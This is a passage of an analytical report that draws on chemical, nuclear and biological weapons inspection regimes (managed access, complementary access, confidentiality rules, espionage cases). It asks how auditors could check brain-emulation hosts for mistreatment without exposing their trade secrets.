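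The workshop's remedy was for inspectors to offer to do all their analysis in front of the inspected state's representatives, with no blinding. The inspectors would see the full spectrum, but the owner would know exactly what they had seen and could hold them to their duty of confidentiality. A firm might accept this if it trusted the inspectors' discretion, but probably not if it thought a single leak could ruin it. Using the plant's own instruments would save a lot of time, but the inspectors would trust the results only if they kept full control of the analysis.

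The workshop's example of random selective access was the laboratory where D.I.R.E. opened only five of 15 rooms, drawn at random. The team in the story accepted this, but some participants thought it was probably a misuse of the method. Random selection works best when the buildings or rooms look alike from the outside and serve the same basic purpose, as storage bunkers do. These participants also thought it could be useful in nuclear weapons plants, where a complete tour would reveal too much about how the weapons are made.

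Inspectors lose nothing by choosing at random among identical bunkers, because they have no reason to prefer one. But the rooms of a laboratory differ, and a random draw ignores clues. One room may have unusually heavy ventilation, for example, or a better lock than its neighbors. Several participants argued that the team should have made an "informed" selection by walking through the whole building with the doors open and then picking five rooms to examine in detail.

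The treaty supported them. Paragraph 48 refers to inspectors selecting buildings "of their choice", and the British let their inspectors choose freely. The choice matters because the site can't predict it. D.I.R.E. kept the number of rooms small and took away the inspectors' judgment. It used the British method's name but left out what had made the method persuasive.

### Evidence from outside the door

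When a state keeps inspectors out of a room entirely, what they can verify depends on the alternative means it offers. Instruments can partly substitute for entry. Cooper mentions X-rays, ultrasound and neutron activation analysis (which identifies elements by irradiating them) as ways to find out what a munition contains without opening it. The inspectors at the Royal Air Force station had no portable equipment of this kind. Cooper writes that with it, the British could have shown rather simply that the weapons in the bunkers were not chemical. Wallace adds that the site's own staff can take measurements with calibrated equipment supplied by the visitors, and that if the two sides disagree about an object, they can photograph it and note the dispute.

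*Managed Access by Controlled Sensing (MACS)* (1994) describes a prototype that Brookhaven National Laboratory built to give an inspector a "virtual presence" in areas the inspector could not enter. The US Defense Nuclear Agency paid for it. A site employee moves a mobile unit through the closed area while the inspector watches the video from a base station elsewhere and talks to the employee over a two-way audio link.

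The two main reasons to keep inspectors out of such a place were that it might be dangerous and that, as *Managed Access by Controlled Sensing (MACS)* puts it, "knowledgeable persons" might learn sensitive things there beyond the purpose of the inspection. An expert can learn a lot from a glance around a room, and a camera at least limits what the expert sees.

Video alone would be easy to fake because the employee could film a different room. The designers therefore included equipment to locate the mobile unit and measure distances, so that the inspector could compare the size of a room with the floor plan. If a room were two meters shorter than the plan showed, the inspector would have a reason to ask about the wall. The site could also offer to attach other instruments. The designers used internationally available commercial equipment where possible, which would presumably make it easier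 for a foreign inspector to check it for tampering.

Under MACS, the site's employee still controls where the camera points. The inspector can ask the employee to turn left, and can report a refusal, but will not notice something in passing, as the team leader in the D.I.R.E. story noticed the high-security area on the way out of the laboratory. MACS has never been tested in a real challenge inspection. It would suit a search for large objects in a room better than a search of a data center, where a camera would mostly show rows of similar cabinets.

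## How does the IAEA's complementary access work?

Unlike challenge inspections, the IAEA's short-notice visits under Additional Protocols have a track record, which goes back to the late 1990s. The IAEA calls these visits complementary access because they supplement the routine inspections under a state's basic safeguards agreement. Routine inspectors mostly check nuclear material that the state has declared, whereas complementary access helps the IAEA look for undeclared material and activities. The IAEA decides when to request access, so no rival government has to make an accusation.

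### What Iraq hid next door

In 1991, after the Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons program while the IAEA was inspecting the country. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) reports that some of the work went on at inspected sites, in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. Iraq was breaking its safeguards agreement, which covered all nuclear material in the country. But the agreement essentially confined inspectors to certain points in declared facilities and gave the IAEA little information about nuclear activities elsewhere.

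The IAEA also discovered, in 1992, that North Korea had diverted plutonium from a declared reactor and hidden this from visiting inspectors, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024).

A dishonest host could easily copy Iraq's method by registering one hall of well-treated emulations, welcoming auditors to it every month, and running the others in an unregistered building nearby.

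IAEA member states negotiated the Model Additional Protocol between July 1996 and April 1997, after the agency had spent five years on studies, field trials and consultations. Each state that wants a protocol concludes its own version of this template with the IAEA. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the agreement partly to American leadership and partly to circumstances, including Iraq's inability to influence the talks after its defeat in war. The agreement also required concessions to industry. The IAEA had proposed that states report both imports and exports of nuclear equipment and that inspectors verify them, but the final text requires routine reports only of exports, with no systematic verification.

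### Where inspectors may go

Articles 4 to 6 of the Model Protocol set out the purpose of access and the methods for each kind of place. The less closely a place is connected to declared nuclear material, the stronger the reason inspectors need to enter, and the more easily the state can offer an alternative to entry.

| Place | When the IAEA may ask | Main methods | If the state can't provide access |
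|---|---|---|---|
| Any building or other place on a nuclear site | Selectively, to check that nothing there is undeclared; no suspicion needed | Looking around, environmental samples, radiation detectors, seals | The Protocol offers no substitute |
| Uranium mines, and declared places holding certain other nuclear material or waste | The same | The same, except seals, plus counting items, measuring material and reading records | The Protocol offers no substitute |
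| Closed-down nuclear facilities | To confirm that they really are closed down | As on a nuclear site | The Protocol offers no substitute |
| Declared fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, and factories making certain nuclear equipment | To resolve a question or inconsistency in what the state has reported | Looking around, environmental samples, radiation detectors, production and shipping records | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
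| Anywhere else that the IAEA names | The same | Environmental samples first; looking around and radiation detectors if the samples don't settle the matter | Every reasonable effort, at neighboring places or by other means |

The first row covers buildings near the one being inspected. Inspectors at a reactor can ask to see the canteen or a locked shed without explaining why they suspect it. However, the Protocol forbids the IAEA from routinely checking everything a state reports, which limits the burden on honest operators but also leaves most buildings unvisited.

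When the IAEA has a question about an inconsistency, it must normally give the state a chance to explain before asking for access. It can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The question may come from the state's own reports, earlier inspections, public sources or information from other governments. An inspectorate for data centers could similarly start from a mismatch between the number of emulations a host had registered and the electricity it was buying.

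Environmental sampling would be much harder to imitate. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. These particles spread easily and are very difficult to remove completely, so they can reveal work that ended years ago. A deleted emulation need not leave any such residue.

### Two hours' notice

Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice of complementary access. If they are already on a site for a routine inspection or to check its design, they can ask for access to any other place on that site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The notice must be in writing and give the reasons for the visit and the planned activities.

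Several governments fought hard for more time, as Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) show in the second volume of the same *Review*. Algeria wanted at least 36 hours for every location, and Egypt wanted 48. Syria and Saudi Arabia later suggested that even 72 might be appropriate. Argentina pointed out that getting into private property could take more than 24 hours. The IAEA's staff replied that if an inspector in a control room asked what was behind a door, it would be unreasonable to make the inspector come back the next day.

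The staff also had evidence from field trials in which inspectors already at a location asked at very short notice to see other places on the site. They got in within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases, a figure nobody on the negotiating committee disputed. This shows that an operator can usually find the key and an escort quickly, which addressed one of the main practical objections. But governments took part voluntarily, so the trials couldn't show how a government with something to hide would behave.

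Negotiators also argued about what counted as exceptional circumstances. Japan gave the example of a "hot pursuit". The staff thought this sounded too dramatic and wanted to cover the more ordinary case of an inspector who sees something puzzling and asks for an explanation. The final text does not define the term, and Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the IAEA alone decides when circumstances are exceptional.

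Even these notice periods could be long for an emulation. If a host ran its emulations at 1,000 times human speed, 24 hours' notice would give them about two years and nine months of experience before the auditors arrived. Two hours would give them 83 days, and 15 minutes would give them more than ten days. The host's human staff would have no more time to prepare than a reactor's staff, but the host could use emulations to help with a cover-up.

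### Who decides what is secret

Article 7 contains the Protocol's rules on managed access. If a state asks, the IAEA must agree arrangements with it to protect three kinds of interest:

- information that could help others build nuclear weapons
- safety and physical protection, such as the layout of a site's defenses
- proprietary or commercially sensitive information

These arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from doing what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities, or from resolving questions about the state's reports or inconsistencies in them.

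According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the state determines which information is commercially sensitive, and the IAEA determines which activities are necessary. A state could insist that the shape of a machine is a trade secret and cover it. But if the IAEA considered it necessary to take a sample from the floor beside the machine, the state could not cite the same secret to refuse. It could still propose a less revealing way to take the sample.

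Article 7 does not state that the IAEA decides which activities are necessary. Greece proposed adding that the activities were those the IAEA "deems necessary", and the United States had earlier asked to keep similar words. The chairman thought this superfluous because everyone already understood that the IAEA would decide. The minutes record that understanding, but a government in a dispute could argue that the understanding is not part of the treaty it signed. A similar rule for emulations should state explicitly that the inspecting body decides.

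The committee put more effort into the permitted reasons for secrecy. Germany wanted to include "classified" information, but the Netherlands objected that a state could then classify whatever it wanted. Australia had suggested national security but later had doubts, because governments could interpret the term differently. The United States, citing its experience of inspections with the former Soviet Union, warned against an approach that would subject everything to managed access. The committee left out both terms and settled on the narrower reasons in Article 7.

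This was sensible, but "commercially sensitive" is hardly more precise, because the state alone decides what it covers. A host could apply the phrase to its software, staffing, temperature logs and complaints procedure. The real limit on what the state can withhold is the requirement of credible assurance, whichever label it uses.

Germany also objected that nobody can determine the absence of something. The IAEA's staff answered that they did not claim to do this for a whole country, but that it should be possible at a specific location. The final wording requires only credible assurance, and the United States suggested adding the word "credible". This modest standard works because inspectors know roughly what undeclared nuclear work would involve, but a welfare inspectorate would first have to agree on what it was trying to rule out.

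A state can tell the IAEA in advance which places may need managed access. In the field trials, states did this easily, and it helped avoid surprises. They only had to say where restrictions might apply, not what they would be. But the Protocol makes this optional and doesn't explain how the two sides should agree on restrictions when inspectors have given only two hours' notice. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest settling this beforehand in a more detailed supplementary agreement.

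The differences from the Chemical Weapons Convention are considerable:

| | Challenge inspection | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Another member state, unless the Executive Council blocks it | The IAEA |
| Time between learning the place and admitting inspectors | Up to five days with the minimum notice, if the site is undeclared | Usually 24 hours; two hours or less for places on a site where inspectors already are |
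| Grounds for withholding | National security, and confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons | The three interests in Article 7 |
| Who decides what inspectors need | The two sides negotiate, and the state can offer alternative means | The IAEA, though away from nuclear sites a state that can't provide access may offer other means |

On paper, the IAEA's rules look better suited to protecting emulations than the OPCW's. The IAEA can act on its own information, so it does not need a government willing to antagonize another. It can also visit often enough for access to seem normal, whereas a challenge inspection amounts to a public accusation. But like the OPCW, the IAEA cannot force entry. If a state refuses access, the IAEA's main recourse is to report the refusal to its 35-member Board of Governors, which can refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

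The IAEA also shares most of what it learns only with the state concerned. It must inform the state of its activities under the Protocol within 60 days, and of the results of any inquiry into a question or inconsistency within 30 days of establishing them. Its annual implementation reports give general results, not a full account of what inspectors saw in each country. This confidentiality protects companies, but if a welfare inspectorate did the same, customers trying to avoid an abusive host might learn very little.

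### Two kinds of secret centrifuge hall

Uranium enrichment plants are a hard test of any such arrangement. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to increase the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same type of machine can make reactor fuel or, if it enriches the uranium far enough, material for a bomb. Its design is a valuable trade secret and could also help another country get nuclear weapons. Germany told the negotiators in 1996 that a late-1950s agreement to keep centrifuge technology classified had been one of the most effective measures against proliferation.

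Inspectors and plant owners had already faced this problem in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which ran from 1980 to 1983. It brought together the countries that were developing or considering commercial centrifuge plants, including the United States, Japan, Australia and the three partners in the European firm Urenco (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands). The IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, also took part.

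The participants chose limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors could ask to enter a centrifuge hall without warning a limited number of times a year, and the operator had to let them in within two hours. Another option was to keep inspectors out of the halls and measure all the uranium going in and out. That could show whether uranium had gone missing, but an operator might still rearrange the centrifuges to make highly enriched uranium between visits.

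The inspectors saw the outside of the centrifuges and the pipes connecting them, but not the inside of the machines. They could look for changes to the pipework and for equipment that a plant making reactor fuel would not need, and they could take measurements or samples if necessary. The participants concluded that such visits, combined with measurements of the uranium outside the halls, would let inspectors detect the production of highly enriched uranium without learning how the machines worked. The two hours gave the operator time to protect sensitive items, but were supposed to be too short for it to rebuild the pipework and remove the evidence.

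In 2004, Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, using centrifuges that its navy had developed. It put screens around the centrifuges to protect the technology, and the IAEA objected that inspectors could not see enough. Late that year, after months of talks and a visit to the plant, the two sides agreed that the centrifuges would stay hidden but inspectors could check the pipes, valves and connections leading to and from them. The IAEA accepted that these terms allowed credible inspections.

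Neither arrangement depended on Article 7, since the Hexapartite Project came before the Additional Protocol and Brazil still doesn't have one. Ordinary safeguards agreements already left some room for secrecy. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the standard text lets a state ask for a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive step in a process. Inspectors can then treat that step as a closed box and measure what enters and leaves it.

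The IAEA's conclusions about Brazil are correspondingly limited. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) found that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in all 45 states, including Brazil, that had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol. For these states, the IAEA adds, it can't provide credible assurance that there is no undeclared material or activity in the country as a whole. This is because inspectors lack the Protocol's rights to information and to access elsewhere in the country, not because of the screens at Resende.

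In the centrifuge cases, inspectors could reach useful conclusions about a machine without examining its design because making bomb material would have changed something outside the casing, such as the pipework or the enrichment of the gas. This is encouraging for a host that wants to protect its software, but an emulation's suffering would take place inside that software, and the emulation's inputs and outputs could look normal. To detect mistreatment, an auditor would need to find something that it reliably changed outside the part the host was allowed to hide.

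### How often inspectors use it

By the end of June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had Additional Protocols in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) records that Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, so the total should now be at least 146. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Israel, Pakistan and Syria are among the states without one in force. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force.

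Inspectors use complementary access sparingly. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* reports 183 visits that year, up from 140 in 2017. They made up about 6% of the IAEA's 3,011 field verifications in 2018 and averaged between one and two for each state with a protocol. The total number of field verifications has changed little since. The IAEA's annual report for 2024 counts more than 3,150, and Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 for 2025. Neither total shows how many were complementary accesses.

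The possibility of a visit may discourage cheating even at places that inspectors never see, so a low number of visits isn't necessarily a sign of weakness. But it does mean that the IAEA relies heavily on other information. Before it concludes that all nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use, it compares the state's reports with inspection results, public sources and information from third parties. According to the European Union, the IAEA had reached this conclusion for 75 states by its report for 2025 and was still working on it for another 63 that had both the necessary agreements. Reaching the conclusion takes many years for some countries.

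Iran offers the best-known example of what complementary access can find and of its limits. In 2019, while Iran was applying its protocol provisionally, the IAEA identified questions about possible undeclared nuclear material and work in the country. Inspectors visited three undeclared locations in 2019 and 2020 and found particles of processed uranium (IAEA, 2025). They judged a fourth location not worth visiting because Iran had already leveled it. Iran refused access to two of the three for months, despite the 24-hour rule, but the particles were still there when inspectors got in.

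The situation has since worsened. The European Union notes that in 2025 the IAEA could not draw any conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities. Inspectors who lose access can't tell whether material they once counted is still there, however good their earlier measurements were.

### What the nuclear-weapon states kept back

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires most countries to accept full IAEA safeguards, but not the five it recognizes as having nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. All five have Additional Protocols with large exclusions, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains.

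The American protocol is close to the model, but it covers only civilian facilities, leaves out activities of direct national security significance, and lets the United States decide when and where to use managed access. The committee had refused to let other states withhold access under Article 7 for such a broad reason. The British and French protocols have no national security exemption, but apply only to activities with links to states that don't have nuclear weapons. Russia and China provide information about certain trade and cooperation with such states, but their protocols give inspectors no physical access. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, also has a protocol without complementary access.

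These protocols still had a political use. Rosenthal and colleagues think the Model Protocol could not have won approval unless the nuclear-weapon states were willing to accept some of its measures. Governments without nuclear weapons were reluctant to open their industries to inspectors while competing firms in the weapon states stayed closed. The concession was partly symbolic, because an undeclared weapons laboratory in a nuclear-weapon state would not breach the treaty.

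That justification would not apply to emulations, since a welfare treaty would presumably not give any government a right to mistreat them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model because it gives no group of states special privileges. But the United States and China have many of the world's largest data centers as well as nuclear weapons, and either could demand a security exemption as a condition of joining. If either got one, a host in that country could assign its emulations to a defense contract and argue that auditors had no right to enter.

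## Have inspections exposed trade secrets in practice?

OPCW inspectors have visited chemical companies roughly 5,000 times, and there seems to be no publicly known case of a company losing a trade secret as a result. This is encouraging, but a company might never notice a leak and would have little to gain from reporting one. The known abuses of arms inspections have mostly involved governments seeking intelligence.

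### What inspectors must keep to themselves

Managed access limits what inspectors see, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex governs how they and their colleagues handle the information they obtain. Information is confidential if the inspected state designates it so, or if the Director-General judges that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage that state or the working of the treaty. The OPCW's confidentiality policy, as adopted in OPCW (2017), sets three levels of classification.

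| Level | Harm a leak could do | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a firm or the treaty | General reports on inspections, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, facility agreements, unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly protected | Serious damage | Process flow diagrams, site photographs, results from samples, customer lists |

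A document's classification level determines how carefully staff must handle it, and a separate "need to know" rule determines who may read it. Every OPCW job description specifies what confidential information the employee may see. A government gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see confidential information about activities on its territory.

The OPCW can be very strict about classification. Its annual report for 2024 names seven of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons, but calls the eighth "a State Party" because that government asked for its name to be highly protected. Outsiders have long identified the country as South Korea.

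The most useful rule for a data center is probably that the most sensitive papers don't have to leave the site. Inspectors can read a flow diagram at the plant, and the plant can then lock it away. Under the OPCW's policy, this is the expected arrangement for most inspections, and it keeps the document from leaking from headquarters.

Inspectors may well remember secrets they are forbidden to write down. The OPCW treaty forbids them to disclose confidential information indefinitely after they leave the job, but the individual secrecy agreements they sign last only five years after they leave. A company whose process stays valuable for 20 years may therefore care a lot about where former inspectors go to work.

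If a government alleges a breach, the Director-General must investigate. Any unauthorized disclosure counts as a breach, even if it is accidental and does no harm. The Director-General can discipline current staff, and can censure former staff, bar them from working for the OPCW again or take away some of their financial entitlements. In serious cases, the Director-General can also waive a person's immunity so that a national court can hear the case.

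A company that lost a secret would find it harder to get compensation. Under the Annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff. Disputes between a government and the OPCW go to a Confidentiality Commission of 20 people, four from each of five regions. The Commission tries mediation first and, if that fails, makes non-binding recommendations. A company can't bring a case itself, so it would have to persuade its government to bring one.

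The Commission still meets every year (OPCW, *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, 2025), but no dispute over a company's secrets appears to have reached it. A host with billions of dollars invested in its software would probably want stronger guarantees, such as a compensation fund it could claim from directly.

### About 5,000 inspections

The total number of industry inspections has probably passed 5,000, an estimate based on several OPCW documents. OPCW (2015) announced the 3,000th on August 21 of that year. Adding the yearly figures in the 2024 annual report (OPCW, 2025) gives between about 4,700 and 4,900 by the end of 2024. This is consistent with OPCW (2024), which said that China had just received its 500th inspection, more than 10% of the world total. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025),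 the Director-General expected to complete 200 inspections in 2025 and planned 210 for 2026.

These inspections were much less intrusive than challenge inspections. The 200 industry inspections in 2024 took an average of 11 inspector-days each, so a team of four would have needed about three days. More than two thirds were at plants that make organic chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists. *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (Pearson 1997) explains that inspectors at such plants get automatic access to the site but only managed access inside the plant. Inspectors took and analyzed samples in six of the 200 inspections in 2024, and in no inspections in 2021 or 2022.

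Most inspectors therefore had few chances to learn a valuable recipe. They could still do useful work. In 11 of its inspections in 2024, the OPCW recorded issues needing further attention, and in 108 it recommended that governments add information to their declarations. But a welfare auditor would probably need to look more closely at a host's operations than most chemical inspectors do, so the absence of known leaks from chemical inspections is less reassuring for the host.

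The best-known confidentiality breach at the OPCW involved internal documents about a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, rather than industrial information. The documents became public in 2019, and that July the Director-General opened an investigation. According to OPCW (2020), the Deputy Director-General led it with two outside investigators. In February 2020 the Director-General reported that two former officials had violated their confidentiality obligations. Their supporters regarded them as whistleblowers who disagreed with the OPCW's conclusions about the attack.

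A welfare inspectorate should expect similar cases. An auditor who believed an emulation was suffering, but whose superiors had cleared the host, would have a strong moral reason to leak. Conscientious auditors might therefore pose a greater risk to hosts than corrupt ones. The inspectorate could reduce this risk by giving its staff a trusted way to challenge decisions without going to the press.

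If companies noticed and reported every leak, 5,000 inspections without one would give 95% confidence that the risk was below about 1 in 1,700 per inspection, by a common statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). But companies can't be certain to notice a leak, since a rival that starts using a better catalyst may have stolen the idea or had it independently. The public would also hear little about a suspected breach, because the full investigation report is confidential and other governments can get only an edited version.

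### The drug industry's objection

The fear of losing secrets has had a larger visible effect on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectorate or routine inspections. In 1994 its members set up a group to strengthen it, and by 2001 the group had a draft protocol that combined declarations with visits and investigations. Many Western delegations took the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model, as the American negotiator Donald Mahley later complained.

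PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, opposed routine visits but was more open to investigations prompted by a specific suspicion. Companies feared that inspectors would learn about their production methods and unannounced products. They also worried that a visit from weapons inspectors would damage an innocent firm's reputation.

Samples were a particular concern because many biological products come from a strain of microbe that a company has spent years improving. A chemical sample may reveal an ingredient, but a competitor could grow the strain itself from a few living cells on a swab.

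Supporters of routine visits argued that the visits could make trade secrets safer. According to a 1995 British government paper quoted by Pearson, industry had an "overriding preference" for full-time professional inspectors because they posed much less risk to commercial secrets. The paper added that keeping such inspectors on standby only for accusations, which might never come, would be expensive. This is a government's account of what companies wanted, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from the companies. Still, a part-time inspector is likely to have another employer, possibly a competitor.

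Several governments held trial inspections at working sites, including one by Canada and the Netherlands at a large vaccine factory in 1993 and a joint practice visit by Britain and Brazil in 1996. The published findings were broadly encouraging. Inspectors could learn a good deal from a site's layout, equipment, records and staff, while managed access protected commercial information. But like Britain's chemical trials, these were a weak test because the hosts had volunteered and nobody was trying to steal anything. There were also too few trials to learn much about rare leaks.

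In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Mahley told the negotiators that it would do little to deter countries seeking biological weapons and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2024, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*).

The objections that inspections would reveal too little and that they would reveal too much are compatible. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or grow a weapon, so an inspector could learn a lot about a company's vaccine without learning whether anyone had used the equipment for weapons. Welfare auditors could have the same problem if they learned how a host's software worked but still couldn't tell how its emulations felt.

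Defenders of the draft thought the United States was judging it by the wrong standard. Researchers at the University of Bradford, including Dando, argued that it was meant to build confidence over time by making each country's biological work more transparent, rather than to prove that nobody was cheating. They also said the draft was more detailed than the Chemical Weapons Convention and carefully adapted to biology. In the title of their August 2001 paper, they called the American decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments".

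Ambassador Mahley's own later account supports part of their complaint. In 2010 he wrote that senior American officials had never made a protocol a priority, and that government agencies had criticized other countries' proposals without working out alternatives. This suggests that the United States never seriously looked for a version of the protocol that would have addressed the industry's fears, though it doesn't show that those fears were wrong. In 2022 the United States said it was willing to explore verification measures again, but by then the treaty had gone two decades without inspections.

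### Inspectors with a second employer

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. It had much stronger powers than the OPCW has. By 1997, according to Pearson, it was monitoring 86 biological sites and making more than 150 visits to them every six months. It also used remote sensors and surveillance aircraft.

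Iraq complained for years that the inspectors were spies. In early 1999 American newspapers reported, citing US officials, that American intelligence officers had worked undercover on UNSCOM's teams. They also reported that US intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system to intercept Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM had accepted intelligence help from several governments in its search for weapons, but according to these reports it did not know about this operation.

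UNSCOM had good reason to want help, since Iraq kept submitting inaccurate declarations. But it relied heavily on staff lent and paid by governments, which made it easier for those governments to use it. The Security Council replaced it in December 1999 with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees.

The target in Iraq was military, but the same method could work against a company. Suppose a welfare inspectorate installed a sensor in a data center to check that emulations were getting their agreed hours of rest. An intelligence service that tampered with the sensor might be able to collect encryption keys or customer data, possibly without the host or the inspectorate knowing.

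The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this risk by forbidding inspectors to pass what they learn to any outside government, including their own. The inspected state can also check the inspectors' equipment and turn down proposed inspectors. These safeguards would not reliably stop a government from secretly recruiting a serving inspector.

### Breaking into the inspectorate

An inspectorate can also lose secrets to outsiders, even when all its staff are honest. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after catching them trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network. They had parked a rented car next to the headquarters in The Hague, with an antenna and other interception equipment in the trunk. The Dutch government announced the expulsions in October, and Russia denied that the men had been spying.

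The OPCW was then working on the nerve agent poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, so the officers were probably not looking for chemical companies' secrets. The Dutch said they had disrupted the operation. Outsiders can't be sure that every other attempt has failed, because a successful intruder would try to leave no trace.

An inspectorate like the OPCW is an attractive target for spies because it gathers information from so many places. By the end of 2024, governments had declared about 5,500 industrial facilities to it, so a spy could try to break into one organization instead of thousands of companies. An inspectorate that held detailed records from every major emulation host would be an even more attractive target, particularly if it had copied any of their software.

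### Which losses managed access prevents

The cases above involve three different routes by which a secret can escape, and managed access addresses only one of them directly.

| Route | Example | What managed access does | What else a host needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an inspector sees | An inspector notices an unusual catalyst | Hides the catalyst, if it is irrelevant to the inspection | A lasting duty of secrecy |
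| What the inspectorate stores | The Russian attempt on the OPCW's network | Keeps hidden information out of the files, but does nothing for information already in them | Records that stay at the site, and secure computers for the rest |
| Who the inspector also works for | American intelligence officers on UNSCOM's teams | Hides the same things from honest and dishonest inspectors alike | Independent staff, and thorough checks on their equipment |

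Managed access helps a little with storage and divided loyalty, because nobody can steal or pass on something the inspector never learned. But inspectors have to learn something to do their job, and managed access can't protect whatever the host has agreed to show them. It also offers little protection against a hidden transmitter that can pick up signals through a wall or shroud.

A host should negotiate over which rooms and screens to cover, but it should also ask who pays the auditors, who built their instruments, and where their notes will be in ten years. Otherwise it would neglect the two routes governments are known to have tried.

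### How far the chemical record applies to software

The OPCW's confidentiality rules would transfer to data centers fairly easily. A host could keep sensitive records on its own premises, and auditors could sign the same kind of secrecy agreement as chemical inspectors. The low rate of known leaks is less likely to carry over, because a single leak could harm a host far more than it would a chemical company.

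A chemical company's advantage usually depends on many things, including its catalysts, operating temperatures, equipment, suppliers and experienced staff, so a competitor who obtained one flow diagram would still have to work out the rest and build a plant. If the competitor instead obtained a complete copy of a host's software, it could run the software as soon as it had enough hardware. The host might not notice the theft, because it would still have its own copy.

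File size limits what a thief could realistically take. By rough estimate, a brain model with 47.8 trillion synapses, the size of the largest one described by Zanichelli and colleagues, would take up about 191 terabytes if each synapse needed four bytes. It would fit on ten large hard drives, or pass through a 10-gigabit network connection in under two days, well within the 84 hours of a challenge inspection. A real emulation might need far more data per synapse. The program that turns scans into emulations could be small enough for a memory stick. The raw scan of a human brain would be the safest because, at two zettabytes, it would take about 50,000 years to send over the same connection.

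The size of the potential loss also matters. If the risk of a leak were 1 in 1,700 per inspection, the expected loss from each inspection would be about $6,000 for a chemical recipe worth $10 million, which a company might accept as a cost of doing business. For software worth $10 billion, it would be about $6 million. These dollar values are invented, but they show why a host could reasonably demand much better protection than a chemical company, even if its auditors were just as trustworthy.

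Biotechnology is a closer parallel than the chemical industry, because a stolen strain, like a stolen file, can be copied indefinitely. However, the evidence from biotechnology consists mainly of a few friendly trial inspections and a protocol that never took effect. The chemical industry's experience gives a host good reason to let auditors into the building, but not to let them connect their own devices to the machines that store its software.

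## Can evidence of mistreatment be separated from a firm's secrets?

Evidence of mistreatment can only partly be separated from a firm's secrets. Auditors could count copies and check working hours without learning how a host's software works. To find out whether an emulation is in pain, they might have to examine both its mind and the software that runs it.

Managed access suits chemical inspections because the evidence and the secret are usually separate. An inspector looking for nerve agent doesn't need to know which catalyst a firm uses to make pesticide, so the firm can hide the catalyst and still show that it isn't making nerve agent. In a data center, the evidence and the secret may be harder to separate, because the secret could be what harms the emulations.

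A digital computer can't run a brain model continuously, so it moves the model forward in tiny timesteps, whose length the firm chooses. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that halving the timestep typically doubles the computing required, so a firm saves money by using the longest timestep it can. But too long a timestep can make neurons fire in unison when they shouldn't. Linssen and Koene warn that cheap emulations could be prone to mental disorders, including some that don't occur in nature. Nobody can test this warning yet, but if it is right, a firm's choice of timestep would be evidence of neglect as well as part of its cost advantage.

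Other design choices raise the same problem. Storing each synapse in one byte instead of four would shrink a model with 47.8 trillion synapses from about 191 terabytes to 48, but would harm the emulated person to some unknown degree. A firm's method of filling in values that the wiring doesn't determine also matters, since a bad choice could unintentionally leave an emulation anxious or confused.

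However, a welfare standard would contain many rules, and most of them wouldn't require auditors to look this deeply. It helps to sort possible rules by what would prove a breach. (The examples are invented, since no such standard exists.)

| Kind of rule | Example | What would prove a breach | How much of the emulation auditors must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and events | No unrecorded copies or deletions | Records of copies, running hours, speed-up, pauses, restores and deletions | None of its mind, but enough to recognize that a program is an emulation |
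| Conditions | A third of its hours off, contact with others, consent to its work | Task schedules, settings of its virtual surroundings, messages, what the host told it | What goes in and out, sometimes including private conversations |
| Inner states | No severe or lasting pain or distress | Interviews, tests of behavior, patterns of neural activity | Possibly all of it, plus the software details needed to interpret it |

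### Counts and events

Nuclear inspectors already do this kind of bookkeeping. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement defines an area's "book inventory" as the last physical count adjusted for every recorded change since (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The difference between the book inventory and a new physical count is "material unaccounted for".

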